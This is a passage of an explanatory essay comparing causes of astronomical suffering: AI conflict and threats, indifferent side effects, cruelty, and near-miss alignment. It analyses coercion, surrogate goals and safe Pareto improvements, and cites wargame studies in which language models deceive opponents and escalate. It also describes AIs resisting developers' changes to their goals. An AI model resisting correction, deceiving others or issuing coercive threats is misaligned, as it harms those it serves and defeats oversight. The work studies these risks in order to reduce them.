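# Conflict, indifference, cruelty and near-miss alignment: comparing the causes of astronomical suffering

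## What suffering risks are and how their causes are classified

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave this definition in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing such outcomes. Most later writers use it or something close to it. The events are all hypothetical and involve technology that could create or control enormous numbers of sentient beings, meaning beings that can feel.

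Four possible causes of astronomical suffering recur in the literature: AI systems come into conflict and carry out threats; powerful agents cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else; cruel people gain control of advanced technology; or an attempt to give an AI good goals goes slightly wrong. They differ in who causes the suffering and why, which affects how likely each is and what might prevent it.

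### How much suffering counts

"Cosmically significant" implies a very high threshold, but researchers define it differently. Althaus and Gloor mean significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probability. They count only the suffering that people's actions could affect. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead require suffering that vastly exceeds all that has existed on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering that exceeds current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so he denies that factory farming, vast as it is, is an s-risk that has already come true. On a natural reading of "several", an outcome would have to be something like a thousand times worse than everything people and animals now endure.

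These measures can give different answers. If the future by default holds thousands of inhabited galaxies with a good deal of suffering in them, an event could cause more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be a small part of what Althaus and Gloor would expect anyway. In practice the difference seldom matters, because the numbers in the scenarios are so large. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, the suffering would be astronomical even if only a tiny fraction of lives were miserable. But the first estimate assumes minds that run on computers, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. If they could not, the largest numbers would no longer apply, though settlers might still spread suffering animals to other planets.

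People often treat s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but not every s-risk fits the definition of an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and Max Daniel's 2017 talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk) both class s-risks as existential risks. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They call this an s-risk and not an existential risk, because the civilisation has hardly lost any of its potential, yet the suffering far exceeds anything in Earth's past. Daniel later amended his text to allow for such cases, and the philosopher Simon Knutsson's *Ethical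 analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) likewise counts mixed futures that contain vast severe suffering as s-risks.

Sotala and Gloor name three outcomes that mix suffering and happiness differently. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population may suffer severely, but the population is so large that their suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the mostly suffering lives are the majority of such lives across everyone who will ever live. These distinctions matter for ethics because someone who would accept a small miserable minority in exchange for a flourishing galaxy may still reject a future that is bad on balance.

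### Why powerful AI enters the discussion

Suffering on this scale seems to need an agent with enormous resources and, in most scenarios, goals that stay fixed for a very long time. AI might supply both. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people can copy software, and so can scale up its work far beyond what human labour allows. If AI systems also surpass humans at making and carrying out long-term plans, they could direct more resources than any present civilisation does.

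Their goals would determine how they use those resources. Theorists often describe an agent's goals by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. A common example is an AI whose utility function counts only paperclips. Such a system would not want to cause suffering, but it would have no reason to avoid it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, and the paperclip maker is a simple example of failing to do so.

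Lock-in is a state of the world that, once entered, lasts for a very long time. An AI evaluates a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. With different goals, it would do less to achieve its current ones, so it has a reason to resist the change, even when its developers propose it. If such a system also defeated or absorbed its rivals, its goals might shape everything that followed.

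DiGiovanni uses lock-in to answer a common objection to work on s-risks, that nobody can foresee the effects of present actions on the distant future. If some event in the near future fixes the conditions for what comes after, one has to foresee only the steps that lead up to that event. He grants that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are prone to s-risks. The argument also assumes that advanced AI will have stable goals that it values for their own sake, since a system with shallow or shifting goals would have much less reason to protect them.

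An aligned AI system could still cause astronomical suffering, because it serves the people who control it, and they may be cruel or may not care about digital minds. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

### Baumann's three classes

Baumann sorts s-risks by the mechanism that produces the suffering. An *incidental* s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to create a lot of suffering. The agents responsible are indifferent to it, or would prefer to avoid it but are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to do so. Baumann gives economic production, scientific simulation and entertainment as possible motives.

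An *agential* s-risk arises when an agent actively and intentionally causes harm. Sadism is the most obvious motive. Baumann adds hatred of an outgroup, the desire for revenge on wrongdoers, and threats made to force the other side to yield in an escalating conflict. The class covers harm by agents who want suffering for its own sake and by agents who use it as a tool, since both act intentionally.

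A *natural* s-risk arises without any powerful agent. Baumann's example is the suffering of wild animals, which make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and face hunger, disease, injury and predation. Similar suffering would be a natural s-risk if it were common on many planets, now or in the future. If human settlers carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would classify the resulting suffering as incidental, because an agent's project had caused it.

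He finds natural s-risks less worrying, partly because nobody has observed alien life, which suggests that nothing comparable to wild animal suffering is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale. The first reason is fairly weak. DiGiovanni replies that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not imply the absence of sentient ones, and he cites an estimate that the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life. Astronomers would struggle to detect animals on most of them.

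A better reason to give natural s-risks less attention is that people can affect them only by first acquiring the power to reach other planets. DiGiovanni points out that the same power would let people cause incidental and agential s-risks. He therefore favours making future agents more willing to help beings elsewhere if they settle space anyway, rather than encouraging them to settle space to help those beings. Baumann also sets aside suffering in regions that no one can ever reach, which he considers lamentable but not worth effort.

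### Four pathways across the classes

The four pathways from the literature do not line up with these classes, because different pathways can lead to suffering that looks much the same. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, runs enormous numbers of simulated minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor list several ways this could happen. The AI's designers might have taught it to care only about humans, so that it disregards other minds. Alignment might have failed altogether and left it indifferent. It might create the minds to extort another agent that cares about suffering. Or its creators might have told it to give every living human a planet or galaxy to rule without restriction, in which case some of those humans would almost certainly turn to cruelty. These causes correspond fairly closely to near-miss alignment, indifference, conflict and malevolence, in that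 order.

Conflict and malevolence both belong to the agential class, but the motives differ. A sadistic ruler wants the suffering itself and will go on wanting it when offered something else. An agent that carries out a threat wants compliance, and would normally prefer to get it without inflicting harm. Better bargaining could therefore help with conflict but would do little about malevolence. Daniel's talk separates them for roughly this reason, dividing causes into evil intent, accident and conflict. In his opening example, a man makes an uploaded human mind live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds, solely to break her will so that she obeys her owner.

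War also causes suffering that nobody uses as a threat or enjoys, such as that of the combatants, so part of the conflict pathway could count as incidental. Not all writers draw the line where Baumann does. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, classes as agential s-risks "negative-sum strategic interactions", in which the parties together lose more than they gain. But it also classes as agential some harm done out of indifference to other groups, which would often be incidental under Baumann's definition.

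Near misses are the hardest cause to classify because they can lead to either agential or incidental s-risks. In each case, an alignment effort has nearly succeeded. DiGiovanni classifies near misses as agential. He argues that most goals an AI could have don't specifically concern suffering, whereas an AI that has nearly acquired the goal of reducing suffering treats it as highly relevant. A small error in training could then leave the AI trying to increase suffering, which would make the harm intentional. Sotala and Gloor discuss a broader category, flawed realization, in which the AI gets human values mostly right but one flaw ruins the result. They give the example of some people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave such a value too much weight would permit great pain without aiming at it, so the suffering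 would be a by-product.

Even a complete account of the four causes would leave out what Baumann calls *unknown* s-risks, which people cannot yet conceive of, as opposed to *known* ones. He compares our position to that of medieval scholars, who could not have anticipated the atomic bomb. Unknown s-risks might come from unforeseen side effects, new motives for cruelty, or the discovery that the universe already contains astronomical natural suffering. He allows that all his examples together might make up only a small share of the total. Vivid scenarios can therefore mislead, since people tend to treat examples that come easily to mind as typical.

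The Center for Reducing Suffering, the research group that hosts Baumann's typology, argues that having many independent routes to astronomical suffering makes it much more likely that at least one comes true, even if each is improbable. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of nearly 10%. That calculation depends on the routes being independent, but several of them need space settlement or digital minds that can suffer. The combined probability of routes that share a precondition cannot exceed the probability of that precondition.

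### Suffering-focused ethics

Much of this literature comes from people who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, significantly higher priority than other goals. Some versions give suffering extra weight but allow a large enough gain in happiness to outweigh it. Others give it lexical priority, so that no amount of happiness can justify an increase in certain kinds of suffering. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, so they consider 10²⁰ miserable lives as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. Sotala and Gloor write that, on this view, even astronomical suffering might be acceptable if it made even greater happiness possible.

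People can compare the causes of s-risks without taking a side in this dispute, which is mainly about how much effort s-risks deserve compared with other problems. A classical utilitarian who puts most of her effort into preventing human extinction still has a reason to know which source of suffering is largest and easiest to reduce. Knutsson notes that someone can give suffering special importance without thinking that happiness is worthless, although he himself doubts that positive value exists.

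Values enter the comparison when one pathway would produce an immense quantity of moderate suffering and another a smaller quantity of torture. Someone who thinks that no number of minor pains is as bad as an instant of torture will worry more about the second, while someone who adds up all suffering may worry more about the first. This could easily matter when comparing drudgery among digital workers with deliberate torment by a sadist or an extortionist.

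### Three questions for each pathway

To compare the four pathways, we need to know how likely each one is, how much suffering it would produce, and how far people could prevent it. Sotala and Gloor apply the same three tests when they argue that s-risks as a whole deserve work. Multiplying probability by amount gives the expected suffering. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 units of suffering and a 1 in 10 chance of 10 units both have an expected suffering of one unit. The choice between two such pathways can then depend on tractability, which is how much of a risk a given amount of work would remove. If a year of research could halve the less likely risk but remove only a hundredth of the more likely one, the research should go to the less likely one.

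Daniel warns that although s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do, because they might be too improbable or too hard to influence. He also asks how neglected the work is, since the most effective opportunities in a crowded field have probably been taken. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

Probability estimates vary widely even for s-risks as a whole. Daniel thought they were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. 80,000 Hours guesses that they are much less likely than extinction, but cautions that the shortage of research makes it hard to know. Neither estimate is based on data. Baumann observes that the field lacks clear feedback loops, especially for scenarios without comparable precedents, so a conventional evidence-based approach does not straightforwardly apply.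 DiGiovanni suggests judging each mechanism by its plausibility and its historical precedents. Some mechanisms have many more precedents than others.

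## Suffering caused by conflict and threats between AI systems

People have fought wars and extorted one another throughout history, often without wanting the harm for its own sake. DiGiovanni expects the known causes of war between rational humans to apply to superhuman AI systems, insofar as game theory describes how those systems behave. AI systems that all prefer peace could still fight a war that leaves them all worse off, or create suffering as a tactic against a rival.

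### Why agents that prefer peace may still fight

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Country A would win a war 60% of the time, and the war would cost each side 20. On average, fighting is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. If they split the territory 60 to 40 instead, each would be 20 better off. A split that both sides prefer to war exists whenever war is costly, both sides agree on the odds and they can divide the territory, so it's puzzling that rational leaders ever fight.

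The political scientist James Fearon proposed an influential set of explanations for war in 1995. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni applied this kind of analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work.

One explanation for conflict is private information, such as how strong a country's army is or how much it minds fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, war would cost each of them 20, and A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak. A strong B would win 60% of wars, so it would fight rather than accept less than 40. A weak B would win only 20%, so war is worth nothing to it and it would accept almost any offer. A can offer 40 and be sure of peace, or offer 1 and risk war. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, the low offer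 gives A about 75 on average, compared with 60 for the safe offer. A therefore makes the low offer, even though it carries a 30% chance of war.

A strong B could prevent the war by proving its strength. Claiming to be strong isn't enough, because a weak B would make the same claim. But proof may be dangerous to give, since if B's strength lies in a secret weapon, showing the weapon to A might help A defeat it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton therefore counts private information as a cause of war only where the parties cannot disclose it or have an incentive not to.

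Two sides can also fight even when both know everything relevant, because they cannot commit to keeping their promises. If A expects B to become much stronger soon, A may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. B would be willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would make it keep that promise. Such shifts in power could be common between AI systems, whose abilities can grow quickly as developers add data and computing power.

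Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that some stakes are indivisible. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both want the same holy site. Both might prefer drawing lots to going to war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so. Indivisible stakes therefore lead to war mainly when the parties cannot make binding commitments or have no way to randomise.

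Binding commitments can themselves cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. Clifton calls this kind of failure miscoordination. If an AI promised to lower its demand when the two were incompatible, a rival who could see that promise would have a reason to demand more, so each AI may prefer to commit unconditionally.

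### Whether more capable agents would avoid conflict

Superhuman AI systems might be much better than people at solving these problems. Clifton suggests that an AI could let a rival inspect a copy of itself until the rival understood the AI's commitments. Two AIs could also exchange inspected copies that report back only the information needed for a deal, which would keep the weapon in the earlier example secret. Or they could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

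Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might still fight. They may be able to start a destructive war before they can build transparent successors or inspect a rival's workings, in which case early AGIs might be little better than humans at avoiding war. Even an AGI that could build a transparent successor might hesitate, because a rival could get ahead while it did the work. Some limits may be permanent. A vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Inspection also doesn't prevent miscoordination, since agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

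The obstacles caused by early AGIs' lack of skill or time would fade as AI improved. They matter for astronomical suffering mainly because an early war or commitment could lock in later outcomes. The computational limit would last, but Clifton presents it only as a possibility. The problem of incompatible commitments is harder to dismiss, because it arises even between perfectly rational agents with unlimited ability to make commitments and disclose information.

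Clifton and his co-authors use this analysis to argue that technical research on AI conflict would be worth doing only if AGIs were at some risk of conflict by default, either because they lacked the abilities to prevent it or because one of them wouldn't be worse off in a conflict. For example, some agents might prefer punishing a rival forever to accepting a compromise. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are quite unlikely, but milder versions would narrow the range of deals that both sides accept.

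Research on conflict can make a difference only if ordinary alignment work also leaves part of the problem unsolved. An AI that sincerely tried to do what its overseers wanted might still make a catastrophic commitment before anyone had thought carefully about bargaining. Where alignment failed, developers might still have reduced the danger, for example by avoiding training that rewards agents for beating opponents rather than for doing well themselves. These conditions don't show how likely conflict is.

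### A threat, step by step

A threat is a commitment to do something the target considers bad unless the target complies. Suppose one AI system, the coercer, wants 20 units of resources that belong to another, the target. The coercer creates a subagent whose instructions it cannot later change. If the target hasn't handed over the 20 units by a deadline, the subagent must carry out a punishment that leaves the target 200 units worse off and the coercer 5 units worse off. The coercer then tells the target what it has done.

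Bluffing is easy, so the target thinks there is only a 5% chance that the commitment is real. It expects to lose 0.05 × 200 = 10 if it refuses and 20 if it concedes, so it refuses. But the commitment is real, and the subagent carries out the punishment. The target loses 200 and the coercer loses 5. Both would have been better off if the target had handed over 10 to settle.

Neither side made an obvious mistake. The target chose the option it expected to lose less from. The coercer could not see what the target believed and only had to judge whether it was likely enough to concede to make the threat worthwhile. If *p* is the probability that the target concedes, the coercer gains 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is more than one in five. A coercer that expects two targets in five to concede gains 5 units per threat on average, even though it expects to punish the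 other three.

Once the target has refused, the coercer gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. A coercer that could still choose would keep its 5 units, and a target that knew this would ignore the threat. The coercer therefore commits to the punishment in advance, in a way it can't reverse. People find this difficult because they can usually change their minds. AI systems may find it easier, and DiGiovanni mentions that they could use subagents whose instructions other parties can audit.

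A target that was certain of the punishment would have given in, but Clifton warns that a small improvement in credibility could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make threats they would otherwise have avoided. To illustrate this with the payoffs above, suppose that the coercer can threaten 100 targets, some more inclined to believe it than others.

| Targets that would concede | Coercer's average gain per threat | Punishments carried out |
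|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | −2.5, so it makes no threats | 0 |
| 25 of 100 | 1.25 | 75 |
| 60 of 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 95 of 100 | 18.75 | 5 |

When hardly anyone believes the coercer, threats aren't worthwhile, so it makes none. The danger is greatest just after threats become worthwhile, when most targets still refuse. As the coercer's commitments become even more believable, it carries out fewer punishments but takes more from its targets.

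Another possible solution is for targets never to give in. If the coercer knew that every target would refuse, it would expect to lose 5 units on each threat and wouldn't make any. But this works only if the coercer knows about the policy and believes it before committing to a threat. If both sides commit at about the same time, they collide in the same way as two AIs that each demand 60%.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that refusing to give in makes coercers worse off, so some might punish agents for adopting such a policy, to discourage others. The punishment would target what the agent really cares about. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he accepts that firm refusal may turn out to be valuable. Refusal would probably reduce the number of threats, but it would guarantee the worst outcome if someone made a credible threat anyway.

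### When the punishment consists of suffering

The target concedes if the harm it expects from refusing is greater than the 20 units demanded. With a punishment of 200, it has to think there is more than a 10% chance that the commitment is real. With a punishment of 2,000, a chance of just over 1% is enough, so the target in the example would have conceded. A coercer with 5 units to use on punishment therefore wants the punishment that the target disvalues most per unit used. This has some limit, because targets may find enormous threats harder to believe.

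How much suffering a threat could cause depends on what its target values. An AI that wanted only paperclips would respond to threats to destroy paperclips, and carrying them out might hurt nobody. Baumann considers an AI that has learned human preferences and controls important resources. He thinks a threat against it might involve the most effective violations of those preferences, such as killing people. If the target cares greatly about suffering, the most effective threat may be to create large numbers of suffering minds. An AI with humane values can therefore be threatened in a way that wouldn't work on an indifferent one.

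A threat on this scale would probably rely on digital minds. It would work as long as the target believed those minds could suffer, even if the target was wrong and the punishment caused no suffering.

War causes suffering to combatants and bystanders as a by-product, and the amount depends on how many sentient beings fight or live nearby. Machines without feelings could fight over uninhabited regions and cause almost none. A war could also kill everyone, which would be an existential catastrophe but not by itself an s-risk. A coercer, by contrast, chooses a punishment because it is bad for the target. So although war has more precedents, it's easier to see how carrying out a threat could cause astronomical suffering.

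### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of something the agent really cares about. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals to also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he makes it, she has lost nothing that mattered to her before the change.

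In the earlier numerical example, the target could adopt the goal of preventing the coercer from burning 5 units of its own resources, and care about this as much as about avoiding the original punishment. The coercer's average gain is still 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*), so it has no reason to object. If the target refuses, the coercer loses 5 units and the target loses nothing that it originally valued. A surrogate goal removes most of the harm from a threat that fails, but it doesn't prevent extortion, since the target may still hand over the 20 units.

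A surrogate goal deflects threats only under demanding conditions. It should almost never come up outside threats, which is why Baumann chooses such an odd sphere. A coercer might raise the stakes by threatening both goals at once, so Baumann suggests that the target should object more to larger spheres, which lets the coercer increase the pressure without adding a death threat. The coercer also has to believe that the target's goals have really changed. Otherwise it will threaten the original goal, and the target will be no better off than before.

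Threats against the surrogate goal should also be about as attractive as threats against the original one. If they are less attractive, coercers will threaten the original goal instead, and if they are more attractive, the agent will receive more threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that the parties will usually not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. The resources each kind of threat requires may also change with technology and differ between coercers.

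### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied players who send representatives to negotiate for them. They found examples where the players could change the instructions they give so that every player was sure to do at least as well, without having to estimate how the representatives would behave.

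A simulated war is another example. The two countries from earlier could agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would but, if bargaining failed, to settle the dispute with a simulation they both trust instead of an army. If A won the simulation 60% of the time and the winner took the whole territory, A would expect 60 and B would expect 40. Each would keep the 20 it would lose in a real war. Unlike a surrogate goal, a simulated war would also spare combatants and bystanders.

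DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over what values to give a successor. A demands a 50% share no matter what. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. With a safe Pareto improvement, each would keep its demand but add a clause that if the talks failed and the other side had agreed to the same clause, they would compete for control without doomsday devices. They would still fight, but both would prefer this to the original outcome.

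DiGiovanni points out that this approach doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair or to change their demands. Many other ways of reducing conflict require at least one of these. A party that lowers its demands becomes easier to exploit, and one that raises them makes conflict more likely.

### Why agents might not adopt them

If these arrangements help everyone, we might expect capable agents to use them without outside help. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so. One problem is that if B knows a failed negotiation will lead only to a simulated war, it might demand more than it otherwise would, and A might then refuse to take part. One solution is for each agent to commit to the demands it would make if the other refused to take part. The agents might also fight over which safe Pareto improvement to use.

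*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that choose conditional commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarises the main result of this work, which is that agents transparent enough to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. They can use strategies that leave each agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely to the other side. In the doomsday case, A would do at least as well as if it received a 20% share, and B at least as well as if it received 50%.

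That result depends on strong assumptions. Agents must choose their commitments independently, and each must be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Each agent must also believe that rivals who opt out won't bargain harder against it because it took part. DiGiovanni's agenda treats these assumptions as open problems, and says that unpublished work suggests the argument may not need the independence assumption.

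People could also accidentally prevent AI systems from adopting safe Pareto improvements. For safety, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. An agent that decides what to demand before adopting a surrogate goal may also ask for too much, knowing that failure won't harm anything it cares about at that point. Adopting the goal first would give it a stake in the threats that follow, and so a reason to keep its demands reasonable.

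The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that it had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies that would make advanced AI more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. The case for this work is strongest if dangerous conflicts or commitments come early, because agents that survived long enough to think the matter through would have good reasons to adopt safe Pareto improvements on their own.

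### Experiments with language models

Researchers have recently begun to test how language models behave in bargaining and conflict. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give models the surrogate goal of preventing others from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often to both versions, and they estimated how often it did by sampling 20 responses per scenario.

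The researchers compared several methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. A three-step procedure used one prompt to check whether the text contained a surrogate threat, a second to translate it into an ordinary threat, and a third to get the model's response to the translation. The final prompt therefore left out the fact that the threatened act was harmless. Fine-tuning made responses to surrogate threats most similar to responses to ordinary threats. The three-step procedure was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse.

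A surrogate goal should have no effect outside threats, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money for other reasons. In these scenarios, the three-step procedure changed the models' probability of intervening by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 when it didn't. With GPT-3.5, the three-step procedure gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 threat scenarios, because the model refused to translate many of the threats.

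In early tests, some models tended never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to write special instructions to correct both tendencies before they could test surrogate goals.

Most of these models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations old when the paper came out, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer ones. The experiment also tested only the target of the threats. The threats were written into the scenarios, so no opposing agent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to threaten it. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a model can be made to respond to harmless threats as if they were harmful, which is a necessary step, but they did not show that a coercer would switch to making harmless threats.

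Other studies let models make the threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed the most capable models available in simulated nuclear crises. Without being told to, the models reasoned about credibility and reputation. They also tried to deceive their opponents and adapted as the crises went on. Finding each other highly credible sometimes sped up the conflict rather than preventing it, which fits Clifton's warning that being better able to make commitments doesn't reliably bring peace. Context also mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient and skilful in open-ended crises but vulnerable to nuclear gambles when there was a deadline.

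*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight frontier models on expert-written scenarios covering four areas of nuclear policy. The models almost never used nuclear weapons but threatened to use them far more often. Their answers often changed from one run to the next, and the models that escalated most were also among the least consistent. If AI agents bargained this way in practice, their rivals would find it hard to tell real threats from bluffs, and misjudging a threat led to disaster in the numerical example.

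*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models each controlled eight simulated nations over 14 days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, even though some games began without conflict.

These simulations are weak evidence about future AI systems. The models may have been imitating strategic writing from their training data, and nothing real was at stake. None of the experiments involved threats to create suffering, or agents that could make irrevocable commitments. The experiments do show that training a model to be more capable doesn't automatically make it good at avoiding conflict. DiGiovanni also reports, from experience rather than a formal test, that current models are mostly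 poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

### What determines likelihood and severity

Conflict requires at least two powerful agents whose goals clash. If one AI or one government gained control of everything within reach, conflict would no longer be a source of risk unless that AI or government later met another civilisation. If several agents remained, the danger would depend largely on the order in which they gained certain abilities, and would be greatest if they could make binding threats and cause enormous destruction before they could verify each other's commitments or set up safe Pareto improvements.

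For a threat to cause astronomical suffering, the target must care about suffering and the coercer must be able to cause it on a vast scale. The target must also refuse or be unable to comply, and the coercer must have bound itself so firmly that it carries out the punishment anyway. Each of these conditions makes the outcome less likely.

The severity of a punishment depends on how many resources the coercer commits, how much suffering each unit can produce, and how long the punishment lasts. The coercer will want to commit few resources because it would rather use them for its own goals, but if it controlled a galaxy, even a small share could produce a vast punishment. A punishment with a fixed end would be far less bad than one that continued until the target complied, especially if the target had been destroyed or had bound itself never to give in.

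Larger threats frighten more targets into conceding, so coercers would carry out fewer of them, but suffering could still increase. If 60% of targets refuse when the punishment causes 200 units of suffering, the average harm is 120 units per threat. If the punishment causes 2,000 units, the average harm is greater unless 6% or fewer refuse.

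## Suffering as a side effect of economic or computational processes

An agent could cause vast suffering that nobody in charge wants or even thinks about, because the most efficient way to get something else involves minds that suffer. For example, an AI that wants to settle a galaxy might need a trillion worker minds. If workers that feel something like pain learn their jobs faster, the AI has a reason to build them. It would build painless workers instead if they were more efficient. Unlike coercion, in which an agent inflicts suffering because its target cares about it, this could happen even if a single AI controlled everything within reach.

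### Slavery and factory farming as precedents

DiGiovanni gives slavery as an example of the same mechanism. Slaveholders wanted cheap labour, and apart from corporal punishment, most of the suffering they caused wasn't their aim. They allowed it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that the transatlantic trade carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

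Factory farming involves far larger numbers. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Fish would add to these totals. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, not because they want the animals to suffer. DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history.

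In both cases, the people who gained were not the ones who suffered, and the victims had little power to bargain for better treatment. Digital minds might well start in the same position, since companies would own the hardware they run on. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that people could end up using more AI systems than animals, and could increase their use more quickly.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Farmed animals could already suffer before they were farmed, whereas the builders of digital minds would choose the design and might be able to leave suffering out. The evidence that animals feel pain is also much stronger. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of it, and no scientific body has reached a similar conclusion about software. However, human societies can change their minds, as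 they did when they abolished slavery, while an AI with locked-in goals might never do so.

People disagree about what the precedents imply for the long run. West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, describes people as "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people put up with cruelty when it's the easiest way to get what they want, so better technology may remove the reason for it. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells might one day undercut factory farms. But efficiency helps the victims only when the painless method is also the cheaper one. Technology also made factory farming possible, and the number of animals killed rose about sevenfold during fifty years of rapid technical progress.

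### The price of avoiding suffering

Suppose a company runs ten billion digital workers that suffer. Another design does the same work without suffering but costs 3% more. The company would prefer its workers not to suffer, but it will pay at most 1% extra for that, so it keeps the design it has. If engineers then reduce the extra cost to 0.5%, the company switches and the suffering ends, even though the company cares no more about its workers than before.

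Suffering persists when avoiding it takes more resources than the agent is willing to give up. An indifferent agent will give up nothing, so it would keep a process that causes suffering even if a painless design needed only 0.01% more resources. If the painless design needed 0.01% less, the same agent would adopt it. An indifferent AI's choice therefore depends on which design uses fewer resources, while for people who care a little, the size of the difference also matters.

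People will pay less to spare workers from suffering if they doubt that the workers can suffer. Someone who would pay 1% extra to spare workers who certainly suffer might pay only 0.2% extra if she thinks there is a 20% chance that they can. If sparing them cost 0.5% extra, she would pay it only if she thought the chance was at least 50%.

Competition can have a similar effect. If the company's profit margin is only 0.3%, it can't absorb an extra cost of 0.5% unless its rivals have to pay it too. Every company might prefer that they all use the painless design, yet none could afford to go first. A law that bound all of them would solve the problem, provided nobody could move production to a place the law didn't cover.

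Even an agent that wants to reduce suffering may cause it when avoiding it would mean giving up something it values more. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism and takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A day's delay would then lose almost 10¹⁹. If robots that suffer were ready a day earlier than robots that don't, the AI might use them because it judged that the extra lives outweighed the suffering.

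### Digital workers and learning systems

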